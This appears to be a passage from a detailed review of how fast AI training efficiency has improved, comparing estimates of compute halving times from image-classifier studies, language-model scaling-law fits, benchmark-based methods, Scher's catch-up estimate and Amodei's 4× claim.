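A nine-month halving time would have produced a gain of about 650× over the 84 months that Hernandez and Brown covered, whereas they measured 44×. The two results are statistically compatible, but the gap is large enough to need explaining, and Erdil and Besiroglu offered two reasons for it.

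One is that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. Early models can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so later methods don't seem to save much. With a hard target, they might need an enormous amount of compute or never get there at all, so the savings look almost infinite. In their appendix, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy, 7.5 for 70%, 6.7 for 80%, 5.4 for 84% and 0.67 for 88%. They conclude that the choice of target can change the estimate about tenfold.

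That is true, but nearly all of the variation comes from the 88% row, which is about as accurate as the best models of the time. Between 60% and 84% the halving time only falls by about a third. And the row that matters for this comparison is 60%, the one closest to AlexNet, where the estimate is 7.7 months. If the easy target were the reason for the 16 months, this row should have come out near 16. (The main text of the paper gives AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7%, which makes the target sound much easier than it was. That is the error rate, and the appendix has the correct 63%.)

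The 88% row follows from the form of the equations. The published coefficients nearly reproduce the appendix figures for the lower targets, so the table seems to come from the fitted curve and not from separate measurements. With AlexNet's amount of data, the curve has a ceiling of about 86% accuracy in 2012, which rises slowly as methods improve. Just below the ceiling, the compute needed is enormous, and a tiny rise in the ceiling cuts it drastically. Hard targets do behave this way, but the exact figure of 0.67 months depends on an extrapolation that Erdil and Besiroglu advise treating with caution.

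Their other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown ran every model, old and new, on modern software libraries. Between 2012 and 2022, chip makers and others wrote much faster libraries for the arithmetic inside neural networks, so AlexNet benefited from software that didn't exist in 2012. This seems unlikely to account for much of the difference, because both studies counted FLOP, and a faster library lets a chip do more FLOP per second without changing how many FLOP a network needs. It would affect the result only for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer from training time on a given chip, and for most models they counted operations instead.

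The two studies also held different things fixed, which is probably more important. Hernandez and Brown trained every design with almost the same recipe, so their result mostly measures better architectures. Erdil and Besiroglu used published accuracies, which also reflect ten years of better training recipes, such as new ways to vary the images or set the learning rate. An improvement that helps both old and new networks therefore counts as progress in their study but cancels out in Hernandez and Brown's.

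The studies also differ in the scale at which they test models. Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy tests every design at a small scale, and many newer designs only help at a large one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, modernised a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. With the same data and compute, newer techniques cut its error by more than half. But a tiny Vision Transformer, a design that does very well in large models, performed badly in its place. VGG-11 and ResNet-50 did poorly in the AlexNet comparison, which looks like a milder case of the same effect. Erdil and Besiroglu used each model at the size its designers chose, so their estimate reflects what large designs do well.

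Nobody has tested how much of the gap each of these differences explains. The true gap may also be small, because the interval is as wide as 4 to 25 months.

### What people have measured since

No comparable measurement on ImageNet seems to have followed. OpenAI's list of efficiency records was the same in January 2025 as in June 2020, with EfficientNet as its latest entry.

The closest later series uses CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a contest to reach 94% accuracy, about human level, as fast as possible. The best times, converted to seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, were 10.4 in 2019, 6.3 in 2023 and 3.29 in 2024. Part of the 2024 gain came from compiling the code to run faster on the chip, which isn't algorithmic progress. Without it the time was 3.83 seconds, 2.7 times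 faster than in 2019, which means a halving time of about three and a half years.

This is much slower than either ImageNet figure, but it is weak evidence about the field, because the records come from three small projects and seconds are only a rough stand-in for FLOP. Progress looks faster over a longer period. In 2011 the best method reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10 with 26 times as many FLOP as Jordan's method needs for 94%. At equal accuracy, this would be a halving time of about 33 months. Since accuracy also rose by more than 13 points, the true halving time must be shorter.

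Jordan also found that reaching 96% accuracy took 20 times as much compute as reaching 94%. Adding one trick for setting the network's initial values to an early version of the method cut training from 21 epochs to 18. Removing the same trick from the finished method lengthened training from 9.9 epochs to 12.8. The trick saved about three epochs either way, and most of the others behaved similarly. Savings that add like this don't compound in the way a halving time implies, and a trick's percentage gain depends on how many others are already in place.

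AlgoPerf, another benchmark, fixes the networks, data and hardware, and lets competitors change only the training algorithm, which is the rule for adjusting the network after each batch. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that in the first competition, the best entry in the category without manual tuning trained about 8% faster on average than the baseline, and no other entry in that category beat the baseline. An updated version of the same method came first in the newer results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026). Neither competition gives a trend over time, but 8% is small next to the halvings in the ImageNet studies, which also count new architectures.

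The estimates from 2020 and 2022 are still the ones used for vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a halving time of nine months for ImageNet, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the 44× gain and the 16-month halving time, along with Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time for language models.

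## How was the eight-month figure for language models obtained?

Ho and colleagues took the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used on image classifiers and applied it to language models. Erdil and Besiroglu were both on the team, so the result is more an extension of the vision study than an independent check on it. The March 2024 preprint and the revised version, which appeared later that year at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, both put the halving time at about 8 months. The revised version gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, which means the compute needed for a given score could have fallen by 1.5-fold to more than 60-fold per year.

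### Perplexity and the 231 models

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p) over a test text, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, and it corresponds to a loss of ln 20, or about 3.

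Ho and colleagues used three benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. The two WikiText sets share the same test articles, but WikiText-103 has far more training text. Researchers had reported perplexity on these benchmarks for years, so a recurrent network from 2012 and a large model from 2022 could go on the same graph.

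Ho and colleagues collected results for about 410 models from 226 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. For each model they needed the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and size of the training dataset. When a paper left out the number of parameters, they took it from other papers or worked it out from the network's design. They excluded models from automated architecture search, as the vision study had. They also excluded models that look up text while answering, compressed models and models that learned from a larger "teacher", because these probably scale differently too. That left about 231 models. In the main fit, the vision study's limit of three models per paper removed several dozen more.

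Training compute follows approximately from two of these numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Most models in the dataset are much smaller. About 80% of those with known compute took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, so the fitted trend mostly describes runs hundreds of times smaller than PaLM's, or smaller still.

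### The augmented scaling law

The starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data.

Ho and colleagues added the date. They assumed that each year of better methods works like a fixed percentage increase in both the size of the model and the amount of data. They also set E to zero, because their data could not pin it down. With t as the number of years since a reference date, the equation becomes

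L = (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × t)

The coefficients α_param and β_data measure how much a bigger model and more data help. The coefficients α_year and β_year measure how much one year of progress helps with N and D held fixed. A new model therefore has an "effective" size and an "effective" amount of data that are larger than the real ones and grow exponentially with time. The two yearly rates include everything that made 2020 models better than 2015 models of the same size trained on the same amount of data, with no separate term for any particular invention.

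The halving time follows from the ratios. Effective model size doubles every

T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

and effective data doubles every

T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

In their preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated α_param = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β_data = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. Effective size therefore grows at a rate of 0.004/0.068 = 0.059 per year, and effective data at 0.036/0.040 = 0.900 per year. The sum is 0.959, so the halving time is 0.693/0.959 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median of 8.4 months differs slightly because it comes from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data.

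In this example about 94% of the progress comes from better use of data. Erdil and Besiroglu found nearly the opposite for image classifiers. But this contrast is weak evidence of a real difference, because neither yearly rate for language models is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. In resamples where one rate was high, the other was low, so the data determine the total much more precisely than the split.

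The example also shows that the total is sensitive to small changes in the coefficients, because all four are small and the halving time depends on ratios between them. In the conference version, β_data fell from 0.040 to 0.030, β_year barely changed (0.038), and α_year was close to zero. With these values, the same arithmetic gives a halving time of about six and a half months, so a change of 0.01 in one coefficient shortened it by about a quarter. The published median for this equation is 6.1 months.

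The formula is strictly correct only if developers divide a compute budget sensibly between model size and data, and many did not. So Ho and colleagues also calculated the best division for a given budget. They then worked out how much doubling that budget would lower the loss, and how long better methods would take to lower it by the same amount. This also gave 6.1 months.

### Choosing among 90 versions of the equation

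There are many reasonable ways to put the date into a scaling law, so the team tried 15 structures. Some allowed progress only in model size or only in data. Others gave each benchmark its own constants or its own rate of progress, gave Transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents change over time. The team fitted each structure with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, for a total of 90 versions.

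They compared the structures using leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each one to every language model except one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for each model. The equation above, with separate constants A and B for each benchmark, had an average squared error of about 0.048 and explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. One structure did slightly better, with an error of 0.042. Ho and colleagues preferred the simpler equation because it has two fewer coefficients and gives a single rate of progress instead of one per benchmark.

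The best scaling law with no allowance for progress had an error of about 0.063. Giving Transformers their own exponents, still with no time trend, reduced the error to 0.057. Knowing only whether a model is a Transformer therefore provides more than a third of the improvement in prediction that comes from adding a time trend.

The researchers also tried an equation that used total compute alone instead of separate terms for model size and data. It gave halving times of 1 to 5 months, but they rejected it because it predicted held-out models poorly and made no sense at the extremes. For example, it implies that a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens would do as well as a model with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

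The final estimate pools the halving times from nearly all the structures, each with its best regularisation strength. The pooled median is 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. (This is once labelled a 95% interval in the main text of the conference paper, but the abstract and an appendix give 90%, and another appendix gives a wider range for 95%.) The preprint's median was 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The interval widened because the team corrected errors in the data and pooled a more varied set of equations.

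The eight-month figure is a rounded median across many equations, and the preferred equation gives six months. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fast end of their intervals. A halving time of 1.7 months would cut the compute needed 130-fold every year.

### Other assumptions, other targets, other years

Most of the checks keep the preferred equation and change one assumption. The conference version gives these results:

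| Change to the preferred equation | Median halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Allow for different vocabulary sizes | 5.5 months | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Include an irreducible loss E | 5.4 months | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| Use only models that saw a benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 months | 1.7 to 12.6 |
| Keep all models from each paper and adjust for their similarity | 4.5 months | 1.5 to 9.9 |
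| Count repeated passes over the data, with diminishing returns* | 5.8 months | 2.4 to 16.4 |
| Count every repeated pass in full* | 1.7 months | −7.3 to 20.2 |

The intervals are 95% in the two starred rows and 90% in the others. The starred rows are also based on a single pass whenever a paper does not give the number of passes.

The last row counts every pass over the data in full, which is a poor way to measure data. Some older models went through the same small dataset hundreds of times, and a model learns very little from the hundredth pass. The row's negative halving time is therefore weak evidence that algorithms were getting worse. The other medians lie between 4.5 and 6.1 months, all shorter than the headline figure.

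In their most concrete check, Ho and colleagues did not use the equation. They picked a well-known model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and fitted a trend to the compute those models had used. With Nvidia's Megatron-LM from 2019 as the target, the halving time was 11.7 months. With ALiBi, a later Transformer variant, it was 16.6 months. In the preprint, they had also tried GPT-2 and Gopher, and got 5.9 and 6.9 months.

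The method counted a model as having "about the same perplexity" as Megatron-LM if its loss was between 2.87 and 3.06, which is a perplexity between 17.6 and 21.3. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this range covers almost two years of progress. Few later models near each target had known training compute. They chose not to rely on these numbers, which seems right. Still, this is the only check that compares actual models directly, and in the final version both halving times are longer than eight months.

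The evidence was less clear on whether the rate of progress differed between benchmarks. The model structure that predicted best gave each benchmark its own rate, but it predicted only slightly better, so this is weak evidence that the rates differ. The headline figure averages over all three benchmarks.

To see whether progress had sped up, they fitted separate rates for models published before and after a cut-off year, and repeated this for every cut-off from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always faster after the cut-off, but the difference was marginal for every year except 2017, when it was large. Most of that difference disappears when the cut-off moves to 2018, which is evidence against crediting the Transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017. The dataset has few models from before 2017, so a handful of early results may be responsible.

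### What the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule were worth

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory of it. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A Transformer can instead use all the earlier tokens at once.

To estimate the Transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a term to their equation that multiplies the loss by a constant if the model is a Transformer. They compared 103 Transformers with 127 other models, mostly LSTMs and other recurrent networks. The Transformer lowered the loss by only about 5.4%, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Doubling both the model and the data takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by only a few per cent, so matching the Transformer's gain with an older design would take about 9.6 times the compute (90% interval 4.3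 to 34.5). Most other versions of the equation gave similar results, though three gave a notably larger gain.

At the pooled halving time, a 9.6-fold saving equals about two years of average progress. Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold saving was much larger, but it was measured on translation. The benchmarks may also understate the Transformer's advantage, which should grow with the length of text it has to keep track of. The team did not control for text length.

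Ho and colleagues used a different method for the other famous improvement, a better balance between model size and training data. In 2020 the standard advice, from a scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, was to use extra compute mostly for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that models trained this way had too little data, and that a smaller model trained on much more text per parameter would do better with the same compute. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues used both scaling laws to find the lowest loss the old advice could reach with a given amount of compute, and then to calculate how much compute the new rule would need to reach the same loss.

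In the preprint, the new rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM. Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, described the gain in its summary as 8 to 16 months of progress. The conference version reports smaller savings, factors of 1.25 and 1.6, which equal about two to five months of progress at the pooled halving time.

In both versions, the saving grows with the size of the training run. In the final figures, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for less than two and a half of the nine years of progress from 2014 to 2023, and the rest would have to come from many smaller improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues instead that these two changes could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, because their value rises with scale.

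### More compute or better algorithms?

Ho and colleagues estimated in two ways how much better algorithms and more compute each contributed to the improvement in language models. The first was to multiply the two gains. A halving time of 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023 makes algorithms about 22,000 times more efficient, and the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period. Effective compute therefore grew 22-billion-fold, and a bit under 60% of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from actual compute.

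The million-fold growth in compute is a generous figure. The team took it from a trend in which compute doubles roughly every six months, but nine years of that is 18 doublings, or about 260,000-fold. Using this figure barely changes the conclusion, since the share from compute falls only to about 55%. The 22,000-fold saving is a larger worry, because no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues noted this themselves, and added that there was little chance of observing one because early researchers rarely trained models on very large amounts of compute.

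The second way uses Shapley values, the averaging method Erdil and Besiroglu had used for vision, to take particular pairs of models and divide up the predicted improvement from one model to the other. Some pairs are below. Percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding.

| Improvement | From larger models | From more data | From better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
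| Recurrent network (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the gains across all the pairs to scale and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The share from algorithms is smaller in the later pairs. They thought this was because spending on compute had accelerated around 2018, not because algorithmic progress had slowed, since the cut-off test showed no slowdown after the Transformer.

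Algorithms get only 18% of the credit in the row for the LSTM and the Transformer, although this was the most famous algorithmic change in the field. This is probably because the equation spreads progress evenly over the years. It can credit algorithms with only two years of average progress between 2016 and 2018, however good the inventions of those years were, and the fit has to assign the rest to model size. The table is therefore a rough guide to the overall balance but unreliable for any single step. More generally, new methods and bigger budgets usually arrived together, so no equation fitted to published models can separate them cleanly.

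### What the figure leaves out

The eight-month figure covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes later improvements such as fine-tuning, and prompting techniques like asking a model to reason step by step. These can greatly improve a model's programming or mathematics without changing its perplexity on Wikipedia.

Like most such measurements, the equation cannot separate better data from better algorithms, and the effect of data can be large. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, researchers trained a copy of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters on each of two datasets of the same size. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in one of them cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% per year, that equals nearly four years of progress, and much of the improvement presumably came from training on text that resembles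 the test.

About 13% of the models had trained on the test text itself, but leaving them out made little difference to the halving time (5.7 months against 6.1). Longer contexts, which let a model use more of the preceding text, are a bigger concern. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% of the drop from all algorithmic progress. They regarded longer contexts as partly an algorithmic achievement, but a better perplexity score from a longer context is not obviously a saving in training compute.

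The data also end in 2023. Ho and colleagues declined to say whether the trend would continue, since the easiest improvements might run out or growing investment might produce new ones faster. They warned that the 22,000-fold figure does not mean a very small model with modern methods could match a very large old one, because some methods help only at certain scales.

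## Do models released since 2023 show faster progress?

Most estimates for recent models show faster progress than the eight-month halving time, which cuts the compute needed by about 2.8× a year. However, the eight-month figure is based on perplexity, which largely misses the gains from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Researchers have to use benchmark scores to capture those gains, but within a year or two, nearly every new model may get full marks on a test that once separated strong models from weak ones.

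### One scale for 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by putting many benchmarks on a single scale. Anson Ho also led the 2024 study of language models. For the 2025 paper, Epoch AI worked with two researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the project.

They collected 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks, and fitted the formula

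score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link them, so the team kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They set the scale's zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year.

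The formula doesn't use dates or compute, so no trend is built into the scores. It describes each model with a single number, which is only roughly accurate. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

To get from capability to training compute, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

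F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k takes models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. Only three families had enough of them: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units. With k known, every other model's b follows from its capability and its compute. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. An increase of that size is worth as much as multiplying the compute by

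e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year, a halving time of under five months.

Nearly everything depends on k, because it sits in the exponent. It was 0.18 for LLaMA and 0.20 for LLaMA 2, which give 5× and 4× a year. For LLaMA 3.1 it was 0.12, which gives 20×. If extra compute buys less, better algorithms have to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues couldn't say why LLaMA 3.1 was different and trusted its estimate less, but they had no strong reason to throw it out. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50× a year. The paper also tried other ways of estimating the rate:

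| Version | Fall in compute per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, models with record capability | 6× | 1 to 50× | 4.6 months |
| Models with record algorithmic quality (b) | 9× | 3 to 40× | 3.8 months |
| k from all models, record capability | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5× | 8.4 months |
| k from all models, record algorithmic quality | 3.5× | 2.6 to 4.8× | 6.6 months |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7 to 40× | 2.8 months |

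The halving time in the third row is almost the same as the eight-month figure from 2024, but it is probably too long. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one slope across all of them attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. The regression in the last row is meant to separate the two effects, which is hard for the same reason. All the estimates also assume that a better algorithm cuts compute by the same factor at every scale of training run, and there were too few models to test this.

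### Two direct checks

Ho and colleagues then looked for the trend in individual models, without using k. For the first check, they sorted models into capability bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started with the earliest model with known training compute, picked out each later model that used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line. In the ten bands with enough models, the compute needed fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

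The bands are wide for measuring algorithmic progress. At k = 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute, so a model at the bottom of a band could need a sixth of the compute of an earlier model at the top, even without better algorithms. The bands also overlap, and the 300× and 400× results come from two neighbouring bands that share most of their range.

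Short gaps between releases can produce even less plausible estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues give this as an example of how the method can go wrong.

The second check held compute fixed instead. Ho and colleagues grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a given amount, then measured how quickly the best capability in each group rose. Across 19 groups, it rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, compared with about 0.3 implied by the main estimate. At k = 0.168, an increase of 0.4 units is equivalent to using about 11 times as much compute, so the two checks agree with each other. But they use the same models and compute estimates, and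 Ho and colleagues considered both checks less reliable than the main estimate.

### The 16× to 60× estimate

A few weeks later, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models released from 2023 to 2025. His main method resembles the first check. Ho and colleagues had put that method in an appendix for lack of data. Scher thought this was a mistake, because their preferred method estimated k from only 12 models.

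He used Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from a company that tests AI models. For a score of 40, say, he listed all the models that scored 40 or more in order of release. He kept only those that had used less training compute than every earlier model on the list, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute. The slope of that line is the rate of progress. He repeated this at every fifth point on the index, up to 65. Some of the results were:

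| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |

The median slope is 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher's weighted average, which gave more weight to the scores he trusted most and none to those of 50 and above, was 57×. He rounded this to 60×, a halving time of about two months. Much of the difference between the median and the average comes from the line for a score of 45, without which the average would be about 25×. After considering other evidence, Scher guessed 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

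As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took about a tenth of the training compute, and did better. That fits a trend of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasoned at length before it answered, and the older one did not. The versions without post-training had very similar abilities.

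One reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the result. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If so, later models could beat them easily, and the trend would partly reflect how inefficient those two models were. The reader suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

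Scher answered by removing the record-setting models one at a time and refitting the lines. Llama 3.1 405B set a record only at the score of 25, and even there another model had more influence on the fit. Without Grok 3, the line for a score of 45 still fell by more than 3,000× a year. When he removed both models from the data, the weighted average dropped from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that the drop in the average was a big change from removing two models.

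Scher's reply answers the objection about those two models, but the line at 45 still isn't believable. All its models came out within seven months, and a fall of 3,000× a year is absurd with or without Grok 3. The median is the better summary because one bad line can't change it much. By the end of the exchange, Scher and the reader also had similar estimates. For one score, the reader expected the compute needed to fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher expected 20-fold.

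Both thought the method probably overstates progress somewhat. Later models are more likely to have been tuned for these benchmarks or trained on their questions. Scher's compute figures also mostly leave out post-training, so for a model like Grok 4, which used a lot of it, some of the improvement from extra compute would look like an algorithmic gain.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute that later models need to match an earlier model's performance. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms when compute is held fixed.

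In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Scher's data to score 45. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about as well and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used roughly a tenth of the compute. The compute known to be enough for that score therefore fell tenfold in a week, but training methods did not improve tenfold in that time. Anthropic already had its methods, and xAI had used a great deal of compute. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached the same level earlier with less compute than Grok 3, but the graph omits it because there is no good estimate of its compute.

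Catching up can also be faster because followers can train on output from the leading model and know the goal is achievable. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because it depends on how well old methods would have done with today's compute, and nobody uses that much compute on old methods. The 6× estimate is closer to a measure of frontier progress than Scher's figures are, because it follows the models that set capability records.

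One comparison avoids the problem of wasteful starting points by using two models trained with about the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores much higher than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Epoch AI used other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the older approach would have needed to match that score, and got an improvement of 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to a 30-fold to 3,000-fold saving. If the later GPT models used for the estimate also had better algorithms than GPT-3, the true figure would be higher. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one benchmark.

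### What reasoning training was worth

Reasoning is the biggest recent change in training with its own estimate. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to teach it to work through a problem at length before responding. In August 2025 Ho and Arden Berg estimated that an ordinary model would need about 10× more pre-training compute to match the scores of early reasoning models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work, calls this as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Ho's 2024 study estimated the Transformer's gain at 9.6×, but measured it by perplexity rather than benchmark scores.

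A single gain of this size can make the yearly rate look much faster over a short period. Suppose pre-training methods improve by 3× a year and reasoning adds a one-time gain of 10×. The total gain over two years is 90×, or about 9.5× a year. Over five years, it is about 2,400×, or 4.8× a year. The rate measured from 2023 to 2025 would therefore continue only if developers kept finding improvements as large as reasoning.

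Some evidence suggests that pre-training alone hasn't sped up. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports Ho's informal guess that progress in plain text prediction had been somewhat slower than 3× a year over the previous two or three years, with post-training adding to the total. Lifland, a forecaster, put the overall rate at about 6.3× a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Its scores may have kept to their old trend because reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of task. A change would also have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data.

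Reasoning models also spend much more compute each time they answer. An estimate that counts only training compute treats that as free.

### The cost of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models rather than training them. They found that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by about 5× to 10× a year. Part of that fall came from competition reducing profits, and part from cheaper chips. To remove those effects, they looked only at open models, which any company can host, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year from better algorithms.

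The fall in running costs doesn't necessarily confirm the eight-month halving time for training, because running costs and training compute can change separately. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of the compute to train that its predecessor did, yet it cost more to run on the same tests because its answers were much longer. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the fall in running costs comes mostly from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. This makes the small model cheaper to run without reducing the compute needed to train the large one.

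The result also depends on how researchers measure cost. Scher found that the price per million tokens for a given score fell by a median of 37× a year, far faster than Gundlach and colleagues' 5× to 10×, because a price per token ignores how many tokens the model uses. The 3× figure is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts it at 3.22×, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×, based on a narrow set of open models. That paper uses the compute needed to run a model because it estimates how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support, while Cotra's forecast depends on the compute needed to train one.

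### Amodei's 4× a year

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving by about 4× a year, a halving time of six months, but gave no data for this figure. He started from the 1.68× a year in a paper his team published in 2020, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers. He thought progress had probably sped up since, and described it as a stream of "compute multipliers", most worth about 1.2×, some 2×, and a very few 10×.

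Byrnes suspects that the figure counts some hardware gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys many more chips, and utilisation drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, the company might call that a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but it has only recovered its earlier utilisation, with more chips. Or suppose engineers adapt the training code to a new chip that handles low-precision arithmetic well. Anyone who counts the saving as algorithmic progress and also counts the new chip's better price per FLOP has counted it twice.

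Amodei's wording suggests that the 4× may include gains from hardware and from running models more efficiently. He noted that the 1.68× left these out, then offered 4× as the number today. Cotra's calculation has a separate term for the price of FLOP, so an algorithmic progress rate that already included hardware gains would count them twice. Better hardware utilisation, for example from a faster software library, doesn't reduce the FLOP a model needs, so it wouldn't count as algorithmic progress.

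Byrnes's other argument is weaker. He calculated that 4× a year over seven years would be a 16,000-fold improvement, which he found unbelievable. Several readers replied that Amodei was talking only about the current rate. Byrnes still thought Amodei must believe in at least a 3,000-fold gain, but he based that figure partly on a guess about how many 10× multipliers there had been. He also says he has no experience training language models.

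Byrnes tested his view on nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. Byrnes attributes about 6× of this to cheaper hardware and 2.5× to using the hardware better, which leaves 40× for better training methods and data. This implies a halving time in FLOP of about 16 months. The split is his guess, and GPT-2 is a very old target, but the example shows how much a halving time in dollars can differ from one in FLOP.

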